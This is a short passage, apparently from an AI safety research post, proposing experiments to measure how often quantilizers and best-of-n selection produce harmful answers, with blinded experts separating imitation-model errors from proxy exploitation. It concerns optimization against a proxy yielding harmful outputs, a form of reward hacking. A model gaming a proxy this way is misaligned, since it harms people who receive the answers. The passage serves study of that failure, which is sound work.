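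Rare disasters would make the experiment large but not impossible. If a quantilizer causes a disaster once in 10,000 selections, estimating that rate to within about 10% takes around a million selections, or 100 million draws from the base distribution at q = 0.01. Small models could produce that many, but their errors might differ from those of large models trained on real human text, and an artificial population may lack the human habits that matter most for safety.

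A cheaper study could use real people and existing best-of-n methods. Researchers would take about 300 answers selected at each of several values of n and mix them with human answers. Experts who don't know the source of each answer would then judge how much harm it would do and whether a person in that position might plausibly have produced it. If implausible harmful answers become more common as n grows, the imitation model is adding to the danger. If only plausible harmful answers become more common, the proxy is the main problem.
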